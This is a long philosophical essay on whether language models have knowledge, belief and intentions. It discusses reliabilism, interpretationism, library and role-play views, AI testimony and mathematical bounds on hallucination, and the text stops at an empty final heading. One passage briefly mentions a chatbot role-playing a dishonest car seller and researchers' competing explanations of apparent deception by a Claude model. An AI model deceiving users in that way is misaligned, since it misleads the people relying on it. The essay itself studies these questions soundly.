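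Broersen expects the gap between what a model says and what it does to persist despite further training, and to widen as behaviour becomes more abstract. The gap should be almost invisible in spelling and grammar, easier to see in logic, and easiest to see in ethics, where a chatbot can explain a principle and then violate it. If a model's knowledge does guide its behaviour, changing what it has learned about a principle should also change how it acts.

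Evidence that models have an internal signal separating right answers from wrong ones would refute the claim that they have no such signal, but not the more cautious view that the signal measures how often people have written something. To test that view, researchers have to look at cases where the truth and common opinion differ.

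## The case that language models know things

A language model could know that Canberra is Australia's capital and still invent birthdays, since people also know some things and make up others. Some philosophers have defended the claim that models know some things by checking models against definitions of knowledge, and others by pointing to how reliable their answers are. A third group asks which beliefs we would have to attribute to a chatbot to make sense of what it does.

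### One answer, five definitions

In 2024 Constanza Fierro and co-authors adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The least demanding is Crispin Sartwell's, which defines knowledge as true belief. Sartwell excluded lucky guesses because he didn't count them as beliefs. People are committed to what they believe and connect it with much else. By this definition, a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it favours that answer under any wording of the question and also accepts what follows, for instance that Sydney is not the capital.

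Models can fail this kind of test even when they have the right answer. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe an experiment in which GPT-4 answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" (Cruise's mother). Canberra is an easier case because people often write both that Canberra is Australia's capital and that Australia's capital is Canberra.

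Justified true belief is harder to apply. Fierro and co-authors credit this definition to Nozick, but his definition left out justification. This is the older definition that Gettier attacked in 1963. A chatbot will readily justify its answer, perhaps by mentioning that Parliament meets in Canberra, but that fact should count as the model's reason only if it helped produce or sustain the answer. The students who told Nisbett and Wilson that their mothers used Tide also gave a reason, which didn't show that it had influenced their answer.

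Williamson holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right, but he accepts that whether someone knows a thing depends partly on the world outside their head. If Australia had moved its capital this morning, every number in a language model's network would be the same as before, but the model would no longer know what the capital is. So no state inside the network could be enough by itself for knowledge. Since no state inside a person's head is enough either, the obstacle for models is whether they have mental states.

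Linda Zagzebski's 1996 definition requires more than any of these. She described knowledge as cognitive contact with reality that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, and she thought a desire for the truth motivates such acts. A model would have to answer "Canberra" because it cares about getting the answer right. Training that rewards correct answers may give it a disposition to get things right, but calling that disposition a motive takes a further argument. The last definition, which Fierro and co-authors draw from J. L. Austin, is roughly that someone who knows something is in a position to get right the things that bear on it. A chatbot does well by this practical definition, since it can also say where the Australian parliament meets and correct a traveller who has booked a flight to the wrong city.

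Whether the answer "Canberra" counts as knowledge therefore depends mainly on what a definition requires besides good performance. Piccinini and Hetherington show that even a definition built on abilities can require more. On their account, to know that P is to know how to represent the fact that P, ground the representation in that fact, use it to guide action and store traces of it. A model may well represent and store the fact about Canberra. Externalists about reference disagree with Bender and Koller about whether learning from text grounds the representation. Broersen's chess example was meant to show that what a chatbot states doesn't guide what it does.

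Most of these definitions also require belief. Humble Knowledge's *Large Language Epistemology*, an essay on a philosophy blog, denies that models have substantial beliefs, because they usually back down when a user challenges them, whereas people defend what they believe. But people also sometimes back down without changing their minds, which weakens this evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, and many said afterwards that they had privately disagreed. Similarly, a chatbot trained on ratings from people who like agreement might retract an answer that its internal state still favours.

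### Knowledge as reliable performance

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. A network that must continue millions of different texts does best if it infers the task in each one, such as adding two numbers or giving directions. Yildirim and Paul take a model's suitable outputs as evidence that it has inferred this "task structure". They distinguish instrumental knowledge from people's "worldly" knowledge, but suggest that task structure may reflect causal relations in the real world and that models may also have some worldly knowledge.

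Paul returned to the idea in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, revising the notions of belief and justification so that a model can satisfy them. The proposal is related to Goldman's reliabilism, since a model counts as having knowledge because it performs reliably. Paul adds that models are reliable in some contexts and unreliable in others. That is true, but it raises the question of how to divide up the contexts.

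Suppose a model gets 98% of questions about well-known facts right, and 5% of questions about obscure ones. Its reliability at "answering factual questions" is the average over the kinds of question k, weighted by how often each one comes up:

R = Σ w(k) r(k)

Here w(k) is the share of questions of kind k, and r(k) is the model's accuracy on them. If nine questions in ten concern well-known facts, R is 88.7%. If users start asking about obscure people half the time, R falls to 51.5%. The model and its answer about Canberra haven't changed, but a reliabilist who picked this process would have to say that the answer is no longer justified because other people asked different questions.

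We can avoid that result by picking a narrower process, such as "answering questions about national capitals". But with no limit on how narrow the process can be, we could pick one that includes only the one time a model happened to give Edda Varnholt's true birthday, and that process has a perfect record. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled place to stop narrowing, a difficulty they called the generality problem.

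James Beebe proposed a statistical answer in 2004. Take all the cases in which a system solves the same kind of problem by the same procedure, and divide them by any factor that changes the probability of a true result. The relevant process is the broadest group A that contains the case in question and that no further factor C divides, so that

P(true | A and C) = P(true | A)

For a language model, one such factor could be how often the training texts mention a subject. Another could be the internal state behind the answer, if right and wrong answers tend to come from different states. "Canberra" would then belong to a group with a very high success rate, and the birthday to a group with a success rate near 1 in 365. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that some factor will nearly always separate the true results from the false ones, until every group is either always right or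 always wrong, so someone still has to decide which factors count. Even so, Beebe's approach suits language models better than people, because researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times and record its internal state each time.

Solving the generality problem would still not rule out luck. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name in 2022. A model trained only on texts from before 2019 would answer "Astana" today and be right. It might have an excellent record on capitals and put nearly all its probability on that answer. Yet it would be right only because the government restored the old name, much as the person in Russell's example gets the right time from a stopped clock only by chance. If a reliable true answer is enough for knowledge, this model knows the capital's name, but most people would hesitate to say so.

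### The clairvoyant who cannot explain

Laurence BonJour raised another objection to reliabilism in 1980. His character Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought that Norman is irrational to believe this, because from his own point of view he has only a hunch, and that a belief held this way can't be knowledge, however reliable its source.

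A base model resembles Norman, because it puts a high probability on "Canberra" without having a reason to trust its own probabilities. If someone asks a chatbot why they should believe it about capitals, it can reply that it learned from a large body of text in which capitals are well documented. But it produces this reply by the same process as all its other output, so anyone who doubts the process has no more reason to trust it than before. Test results would be independent evidence. Developers and users have most of these results at present, although a developer could give a model its own scores.

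Goldman's 1979 paper already contained part of a reply. Goldman added that a belief is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop it. Norman's belief about the President might then be unjustified, because he would give it up if he reflected on his lack of evidence. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool that gives a birthday without looking it up is unjustified if a search would have changed its answer. The answer "Canberra" meets the condition, because a search would confirm it.

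BonJour's demand also may not apply to every knower. Cappelen and Dever ask how a dog knows where its food bowl is. A dog has no reasons for trusting its eyesight, so if it does know, knowledge doesn't always require such reasons. Norman may seem irrational only because he, as a person, could have asked himself where his belief came from. A chatbot is an awkward intermediate case because, unlike a dog, it can discuss its own reliability at length, but it isn't clear that this discussion affects what it says about capitals.

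### Is instrumental knowledge knowledge?

*LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson's reply to Yildirim and Paul, objects that talk of instrumental knowledge treats language models as agents rather than as models. A weather model, for example, may predict tomorrow's rain more accurately than any person could, but we would normally say that the forecaster who reads its output, not the model, knows it will rain.

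Reliability is not enough for knowledge. As Humble Knowledge notes, we trust a good textbook without supposing that it knows anything. Yildirim and Paul therefore need to distinguish a language model from a textbook, and their best candidate is task structure. A model can apply what it has learned to new questions, whereas a textbook contains only the sentences written in it. But a pocket calculator can also work out new sums, so handling new cases is not enough either. The range of tasks a system can handle, or how it handles them, must matter too.

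Whether language models know things depends largely on why people need the concept of knowledge. Edward Craig argued in 1990 that the concept developed because people needed to pick out good informants, people they could rely on to tell them whether something was so. On that view, it would be natural to say that a reliable chatbot knows things. However, Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information. People can learn a felled tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't tell them how old it is. A chatbot returns answers to questions, as an informant does, but whether it is telling anyone anything is part of the dispute.

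Others keep the word "knowledge" but loosen its definition. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* says models have "a form of knowledge" that may not be justified true belief. Introducing a broader concept is fine, and the label "instrumental" marks this one fairly clearly, but the word "knowledge" still invites inferences that may not hold for models. If a doctor knows that two drugs interact, we expect her to remember it when she writes a prescription and to notice if a colleague forgets it. A model with instrumental knowledge of the same fact may do both, but correct answers about drug interactions don't guarantee either, so someone would have to test for each separately.

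### Beliefs that predict behaviour

Interpretationists think that the ordinary notion of belief may already fit language models without being revised. Following Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. For example, a chess computer's opponent can hardly predict its moves by tracing the electricity through its circuits, but can predict them fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen.

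*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) stresses how little this theory requires. The evidence for a system's beliefs is the overall pattern of its behaviour. The system need not be conscious, and no particular part of it has to correspond to each belief. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the theory to ChatGPT. An interpreter attributes a set of beliefs and desires to the system, works out what it would do if it acted rationally on them, and compares that with what it actually does. The best set predicts a great deal from a few assumptions.

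If we attribute to a chatbot the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital and the desire to help its users, we can predict that it will send someone who wants to see the national parliament to Canberra and correct an essay that calls Sydney the capital. That one belief helps explain many different outputs. The belief that Edda Varnholt was born on March 12 explains almost nothing, because the model gives a different date the next time we ask. An interpretationist can therefore treat the two answers differently without looking inside the network, and can deny that the answer about the birthday expresses a belief at all.

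Inconsistent answers are harder to interpret. Cappelen and Dever adapted an example from Douglas Hofstadter and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that a Dave Yeates had done it in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes, at low tide. When they asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no, because the water is too deep. Hofstadter had called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" for similar answers.

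An interpretationist could say instead that ChatGPT believed the crossing to be impossible but also wanted to give users the kind of answer their question called for. This explanation predicts that the model should invent records when a question presupposes the crossing and deny the crossing when someone asks about it directly. If it does, the pair of answers is no longer evidence of babbling. If it doesn't, the interpreter should not defend the belief attribution by adding another desire, because with enough desires one could fit any belief to any behaviour. The attribution has to predict outputs that the interpreter hasn't already used to choose it. Experimenters tried this in 2026 by predicting a model's behaviour from a single belief they had inferred.

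Another interpretation attributes beliefs about text. The model might believe that "Canberra" is the word people would write next, and desire only to write what people would write. This may predict a base model's behaviour better than attributing a belief about Australia. For a chatbot that has gone through post-training, the two interpretations often make the same predictions, and would differ only where common opinion is false. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find that models meet the main conditions for having internal representations, but that the evidence on whether they have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. Beliefs and desires require such dispositions, so for now interpretationism supports only the conclusion that models have beliefs if their behaviour proves orderly enough.

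That would not be enough for knowledge. The outdated model that says "Astana" behaves exactly as if it had a true belief about the capital, so an interpretationist should say that it has one. To deny that it knows the capital, we have to point to how the belief is connected to the facts, which its current behaviour doesn't reveal.

### From what a chatbot does to what it knows

Cappelen and Dever think we can conclude that language models know things without settling on any theory of belief. They treat it as an observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then add principles connecting one mental feature with another. Something that reliably answers a range of questions about a subject correctly knows things about that subject, and whatever it knows it also believes. Answering is an action, actions come with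 intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they set aside whether it is conscious.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines common arguments against attributing mental states to language models and finds that they are not decisive. It favours a modest position, on which it can be reasonable to attribute knowledge and belief to models, but attributing consciousness requires more caution.

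Cappelen and Dever treat talking as people do as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. Their argument therefore isn't refuted by stories like the one about the octopus, in which a system talks sensibly and understands nothing. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be found in the same position. To rebut the argument, a sceptic would have to identify a specific feature that minds need and show that language models lack it.

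Cappelen and Dever argue that we should trust the original observation because people are extraordinarily good at detecting minds. They estimate that people are right well over 99% of the time, since hardly anyone mistakes a person for a mindless thing or a refrigerator for a thinker. They also argue that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, fooled people only briefly, whereas people have now talked to language models for years.

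This runs into the generality problem again. A detector that got every person and every refrigerator right, and every chatbot wrong, would also score over 99% as long as chatbots made up less than one case in a hundred. The high score is therefore little evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Cappelen and Dever partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that if people detect minds by recognising human beings, we shouldn't expect the method to work for minds in other forms. They doubt that people do it that way, since readers readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But in fiction, the author tells readers that the creature thinks.

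The step from answering to knowing is easier to defend. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, accepts that it has answered "Madrid", and denies that it knows. They point out that teachers find out what students know by asking them questions. If Adam rejects this kind of inference entirely, he can hardly find out what anyone knows, and if he rejects it only for chatbots, he needs a reason. One possible reason is that exams work because teachers know roughly how students arrive at their answers. A student who has memorised a stolen answer sheet can get full marks without understanding the subject. Teachers deal with this by asking new questions and having students explain their work, and the same precautions make sense with a chatbot.

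Cappelen and Dever also reply to the objection that models lack justification. They tentatively suggest that a model believes Mongolia's capital is Ulaanbaatar because it is disposed to say so, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare this to a speaker's feel for grammar. People who have heard a lot of English can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and their sense that something is wrong is good evidence that it is. Cappelen and Dever reject the simpler view that the model knows the capital because it was told in its training texts, since at the start of training it understood no English and nobody could tell it anything.

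One weakness of the comparison is that English grammar depends on how English speakers talk, while the capital of Mongolia is set by law. Someone who has absorbed how English speakers talk can't be far wrong about the grammar, but a model's disposition to repeat what people write about the capital is good evidence only if the writers had good evidence themselves. Cappelen and Dever would probably not object, since they say a model is in contact with the world through language that is itself in contact with the world, which they liken to "wearing gloves to get a better grip".

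Cappelen and Dever hold that answering a question requires intentions, and they infer from models' answers that models have them. The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a model can't plausibly have the intentions its words would need in order to mean anything. If models have no intentions and answering requires them, then ChatGPT has never answered a question, even though it seems to have. Which way to argue depends on whether we are surer that chatbots answer questions or that they lack intentions. Millière and Buckner trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and listing a model's correct answers won't settle those disagreements.

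A long record of correct answers still needs an explanation. Cappelen and Dever warn that if Claude doesn't know the capital of Spain, its success looks like an unexplained fluke. But Claude's training can explain its success without a fluke. The people who wrote the training texts knew the capital, and training produced a network that reproduces what they wrote. Someone who thinks models know things will regard this as an account of how they came to know, while a skeptic will say that only the writers have the knowledge.

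## The view that the knowledge lies in the texts or in the reader

Some researchers think language models are like libraries, in that neither "know" nor "confabulate" describes what they do. A library contains the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, but people don't say that the library knows it, or that the library confabulates when one of its books is wrong. On this view, the people who wrote the training texts knew the capital, and the model only carries the information to a reader, who may come to know it too.

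### Meaning copied from human text

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like the library or the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald name this view "bibliotechnism" and work out what it implies about the meaning of a model's words. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer is using it to talk about him. The same word in a later printing also refers to him, because it was copied from what the biographer wrote. This would be true even if a photocopier had copied the page by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference basic and the copy's derivative. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. If models have none of these, their words can have only derivative meaning.

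Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, which a photocopier can't do. To explain how such sentences could still have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. Suppose a program copies single words at random from a body of text and prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word keeps its meaning, but they judge that the string is no more a sentence than a pattern the wind has blown into sand. A second program takes the same sentence from a book and replaces the name. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is new and false, but it has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

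Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve something broader, which they call intelligibility. Grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. By their rough test, a model preserves a feature of its input if the output would lack that feature had the input lacked it. Models trained on intelligible text write intelligible text, but would presumably write gibberish if trained on gibberish.

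This accounts for meaning but not for truth. "Edda Varnholt was born on March 12" passes the test as easily as the sentence about Canberra. But a false date in a library book is some author's mistake, whereas no author ever wrote that Edda Varnholt was born on March 12. A closer comparison is a fault found in some Xerox copiers in 2013. To save memory, the machines stored a single image for patches of a page that looked alike. One company's floor plan came out with three rooms of different sizes all labelled 14.13 square metres, in sharp print. The writer Ted Chiang used this case to explain why he thought of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web. The copier filled a gap with something plausible, without noticing the gap or meaning to deceive. Few people would say it confabulated, presumably because it never had any beliefs about the rooms.

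### The case of Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald defend the library view up to this point, then present a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no training text uses it for him, so the model can't have copied the reference. They also imagine a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist.

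Lederman and Mahowald consider several people whose intentions might give the new name its reference, including the model's designers. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team built a model as a chatbot and another built an identical one only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first could produce meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić add that when a program turns weather data into a written forecast, its designers decide which words will express which data, while no designer makes such decisions for a chatbot's sentences.

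The people who rate outputs during post-training are also poor candidates, since a base model could probably manage the task without them. The name doesn't seem to depend on the user either, because a random program might have produced the same prompt by chance. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader's intentions the most promising source. But they think letters in the sand mean something only if a person formed them, even though a reader can understand letters formed by the wind equally well.

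Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the simplest explanation may be that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism holds that a system has the beliefs and intentions that best explain its behaviour, so for anyone who gives that view some credence, this is evidence that models have intentions. Having intentions need not be a sign of great intelligence, since Lederman and Mahowald also attribute them to rabbits and spiders.

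However, GPT-4 may never have chosen Robespierre. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't settle on an object for the person to guess. Each of its answers rules out some possibilities, and whatever it finally names only has to fit the answers it has given. Marion Starlight could have come about in the same way. The pamphlet GPT-4 mentioned early on sounds more like the work of the abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution. Only the later sentences point clearly to Robespierre.

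If that is what happened, the description gives the name its reference, and the words in the description get theirs from human texts, as the library view requires. Names for the parts of a picture could work similarly, through descriptions like "the circle on the left". Researchers could test the Marion Starlight case by stopping a model after each sentence and asking it many times who Marion Starlight is. If nearly every answer was Robespierre from the first sentence on, that would suggest the model had selected him at the start. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning before answering can also fix who the name refers to by writing the real name there, and such cases are harder to explain on the library view.

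### Playing a character

Shanahan and colleagues extend the point from objects to characters. In their view, a chatbot doesn't commit to any one character, and its replies stay consistent with a range of them. Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026) explains the idea with Hamlet, who kills Polonius because he believes Polonius is Claudius. We can say this without attributing the belief to the actor. In the same way, we can say what the assistant in a conversation believes without attributing any belief to the model. This makes sense of some otherwise baffling outputs. For example, when researchers asked a GPT model what made it anxious, it said that the thought of public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat.

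On this account, the assistant knows that Canberra is the capital only in the sense in which Sherlock Holmes knows chemistry. It also knows Edda Varnholt's birthday in that sense, since a story can give a character any knowledge. But a story doesn't explain why the character is right about the real Australia. If an actor playing a doctor recites the correct dose of a drug, someone involved in the play must have looked it up. Shanahan and colleagues themselves imagine a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth, and suppose that the network encodes the cars' true values. The dishonest seller may be only a character, but the network still holds the information that the seller hides, and we can ask whether the network knows it.

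Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) raise this question in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies all knowledge of DNA. Playing Darwin might change only what the model says, or also what its internal states represent as true. Berger and Dung warn that role-play accounts are hard to test, because good role play looks like the behavior it imitates and the accounts' predictions are often unclear. For example, researchers have explained the same apparent deception by a Claude model both as one character pretending and as two characters, neither of whom is pretending.

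### Models of the texts

In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) asks whether a network models the abilities people used to write the training texts, or just the texts. Klein argues that it models the texts, because a transformer holds information in the wrong format for those abilities. Drawing on cognitive science, Klein holds that people need formats richer than lists to handle language, and argues that the vectors passing through a transformer's layers support lists at best. A list only puts items in order, whereas a tree can also show which items belong together. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, a tree can show that "to the cabinet" is part of a phrase about the keys, which is why the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

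A transformer must still represent facts about sentence structure to predict text as well as it does, but on Klein's account it represents them by other means. Klein doesn't think this belittles the models. Klein describes language as partly a "discourse machine", a technology for making new language from a given context, which people and models have learned to use in different ways.

Klein's argument concerns very simple models, with examples from the first GPT, and Klein archived the paper as a draft, with some reservations. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models lack knowledge. A bat locates a wall by echo and a person locates it by sight, and both may know where it is. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that models directly represent the world. In Ruyant's view, they represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers define, and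 their outputs are fictitious examples of such text that people can adopt for their own purposes.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare models with markets and bureaucracies as well as with print. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. The price summarizes what many people know, including things that no single person knows. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Such summaries lose detail, and Farrell and colleagues expect models to be least accurate about whatever is rare in their data, which fits the contrast between Canberra and an obscure birthday.

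They also say that models hallucinate because they have no conception of truth. But the price of tin rises when tin is scarce, even though a price has no conception of scarcity. The comparison with markets therefore gives a reason to take a model's answers seriously even if the model understands nothing.

### Learning from an answer that nobody vouches for

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) takes up Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information. Thermometers are mere sources, and so are prices, from which a manufacturer can learn that tin has become scarce without being told. We check whether a thermometer is calibrated. With a speaker, we also consider whether they are sincere and in a position to know, and we may challenge what they say. When we learn from what a speaker tells us, philosophers call the source of our knowledge testimony.

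Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines can give testimony. They assume that whoever gives testimony intends to do so, is responsible for its truth, and can be trusted. Trust here means more than reliance. As the philosopher Annette Baier pointed out, a machine can disappoint us but cannot betray us as a person can.

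The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) offers more practical reasons. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, and others can question them and trace the claim back to its origin. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, David has one source instead of two. A model's answer may blend many sources without naming any, so a reader can't tell whether they were independent. This could matter a great deal for a rumour about Edda Varnholt, though it hardly matters for the claim about Canberra.

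One objection is that readers often care only whether a text, such as a bus timetable, is accurate, and not what its author was thinking. Users can also question a chatbot and ask for its sources, although its replies may not reveal where the first answer came from. But the essay mainly criticizes people who publish generated text as though someone had written it. If they checked every sentence first and stood by it, they would be vouching for it themselves. One reader of the essay commented that a model's text would not be the publisher's testimony even if the model had a mind.

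A person can gain knowledge without receiving testimony. Freiman discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's example of automated announcements at railway stations. Fricker calls them "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveller who learns that a machine produced an announcement still has the same basis for believing it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that how listeners get knowledge from a sentence may depend on whether a state that carries the information reliably caused the sentence, whatever the speaker's attitudes. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey described a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately because she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils can come to know that humans evolved, although she doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

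A traveller who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia could be in a similar position. She has found that chatbots rarely get capitals wrong, so she believes the answer "Canberra". Her belief is true, a reliable process produced it, and unlike BonJour's clairvoyant, she has evidence that her source is reliable. So she knows the capital, even if the chatbot has no beliefs. If she asked for Edda Varnholt's birthday and the chatbot guessed right, she would not know the birthday, however much she trusted the answer.

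*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring people to understand the reasons for a claim or, failing that, to consistently assess the reliability of their sources. The traveller meets this standard for capitals. Hila worries that models pass on conclusions whose reasons other people worked out, and that users who get reliable answers will stop trying to understand those reasons.

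The comparison with a thermometer is weak in one respect, because a thermometer's scale shows the range in which it works, while a chatbot may state a capital and an invented birthday in the same confident prose. The traveller has to judge for herself where the chatbot is reliable, using her own sense of which facts are well documented. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to the strategies we use with more familiar sources. Freiman, who thinks neither "testimony" nor "instrument" fits, proposes the term "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine generates without direct human involvement and that seem to the listener like a person's. The term describes these statements well, but their resemblance to human speech is no reason to believe them.

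In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds (2026) explains why such answers can be reliable and still go out of date. Editors and critics corrected many of the training texts, and some effects of those corrections survive in the model. After training, new corrections can't reach the model unless someone adds another route, such as a search tool. Reynolds also predicts that models preserve general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, which readers need to check an answer.

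### Answers that nobody wrote or nobody reads

If the knowledge lies in the texts, it is unclear how to account for a correct answer that none of them states. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, had unusually viscous blood. Nobody seemed to have connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment and called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". A defender of the library view could say that a model that draws such a connection only makes explicit what the texts already contained.

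That reply becomes less plausible as the answers get further from the texts. Models, unlike library catalogues, have now found proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, and proof checkers have confirmed them. If those theorems were already in the texts because they follow from familiar axioms, then so was every theorem mathematicians have derived from the same axioms, and we still credit the mathematicians with discovering them. A reader can come to know such a theorem by relying on the checker as an instrument, but that doesn't explain how the model found the proof.

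A model's output may also have no reader. An agent, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks, might book a traveller's flight to Canberra before she has seen any answer about Australia's capital. Reynolds describes systems that write a program, run it, and revise it when a test fails, so they can correct their output against the facts without a person's help. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were still very far from people's ability to perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their picture of it. Systems that revise a program after a failed test have at least part of that ability.

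Role play also describes systems less convincingly when they act. If an actor playing a thief takes a spectator's wallet home, he has stolen it. Shanahan, in *Large Language Models*, accepts that engineers could overcome the models' present limitations in ways that gradually make it legitimate to say that the models literally have beliefs.

A defender of the instrument view can point out that a thermostat also acts on its readings by correcting the temperature, though it knows nothing. Reynolds attributes error correction to the whole arrangement of model, tools and reviewers, and adds that this arrangement need not be a thinking subject. But a thermostat does only one thing with its reading, while an agent might use the fact about Canberra to book the flight, find a hotel near Parliament and correct a colleague's itinerary. The system resembles a thermostat less as these uses become more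 varied.

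## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

A chatbot may invent a birthday because pretraining makes invention unavoidable, or because later training taught it to guess. Developers could train away only the guessing. Under certain conditions, invention is mathematically unavoidable for base models. Whether the same is true of chatbots depends on whether they can answer "I don't know".

### Facts that appear only once

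In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a base model that predicts text well will state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if its training texts contain none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or, in their example, that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get these wrong.

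The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the statements a model writes, not to the confidence it expresses. The statements that a calibrated model writes with a probability of about one in a million should each, on average, make up about one in a million of the statements in ordinary text. Because only the average matters, a model can meet this condition by spreading its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays for one person, although 364 of them never appear in truthful text.

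We can estimate how often new text will state facts missing from the training texts by counting the facts that appear in them exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose we remove one birthday statement at random from a large collection and look for the same person's birthday in the rest. We will find it unless it appeared only once. The next statement from the same source is about as likely as the removed one to give a birthday we can't find. So if 20% of the statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else, about 20% of future statements will give a birthday that is not in the collection.

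A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and there are 364 false dates for every true one, so nearly all of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala's general result holds with a probability of at least 99%, provided that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

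In this formula, n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts of a given kind, and H is the number of possible false statements of that kind. For lunches, H is so much larger than F that the third term is close to zero. For birthdays, F/H is 1/364, which makes the third term 0.82, too large for the formula to give a useful minimum.

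In 2025 Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness and extended the result to models that answer questions. For birthdays, their version is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, s, is the share of the N training examples that give a person's birthday found nowhere else in the training data, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. A calibrated model could provably keep its errors down to about 20.1%, so the minimum is close to what such a model can achieve. With only 10,000 examples, the formula would subtract 0.90 for the term containing N and give no useful minimum.

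These percentages assume that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training texts mention them. Einstein's birthday appears so often that questions about it add almost nothing to the error rate. The formula also poorly predicts any particular model's error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns studied how hallucination depends on miscalibration and on facts that appear once. They found that the size of each effect varied widely with the model and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions.

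### Writing is harder than checking

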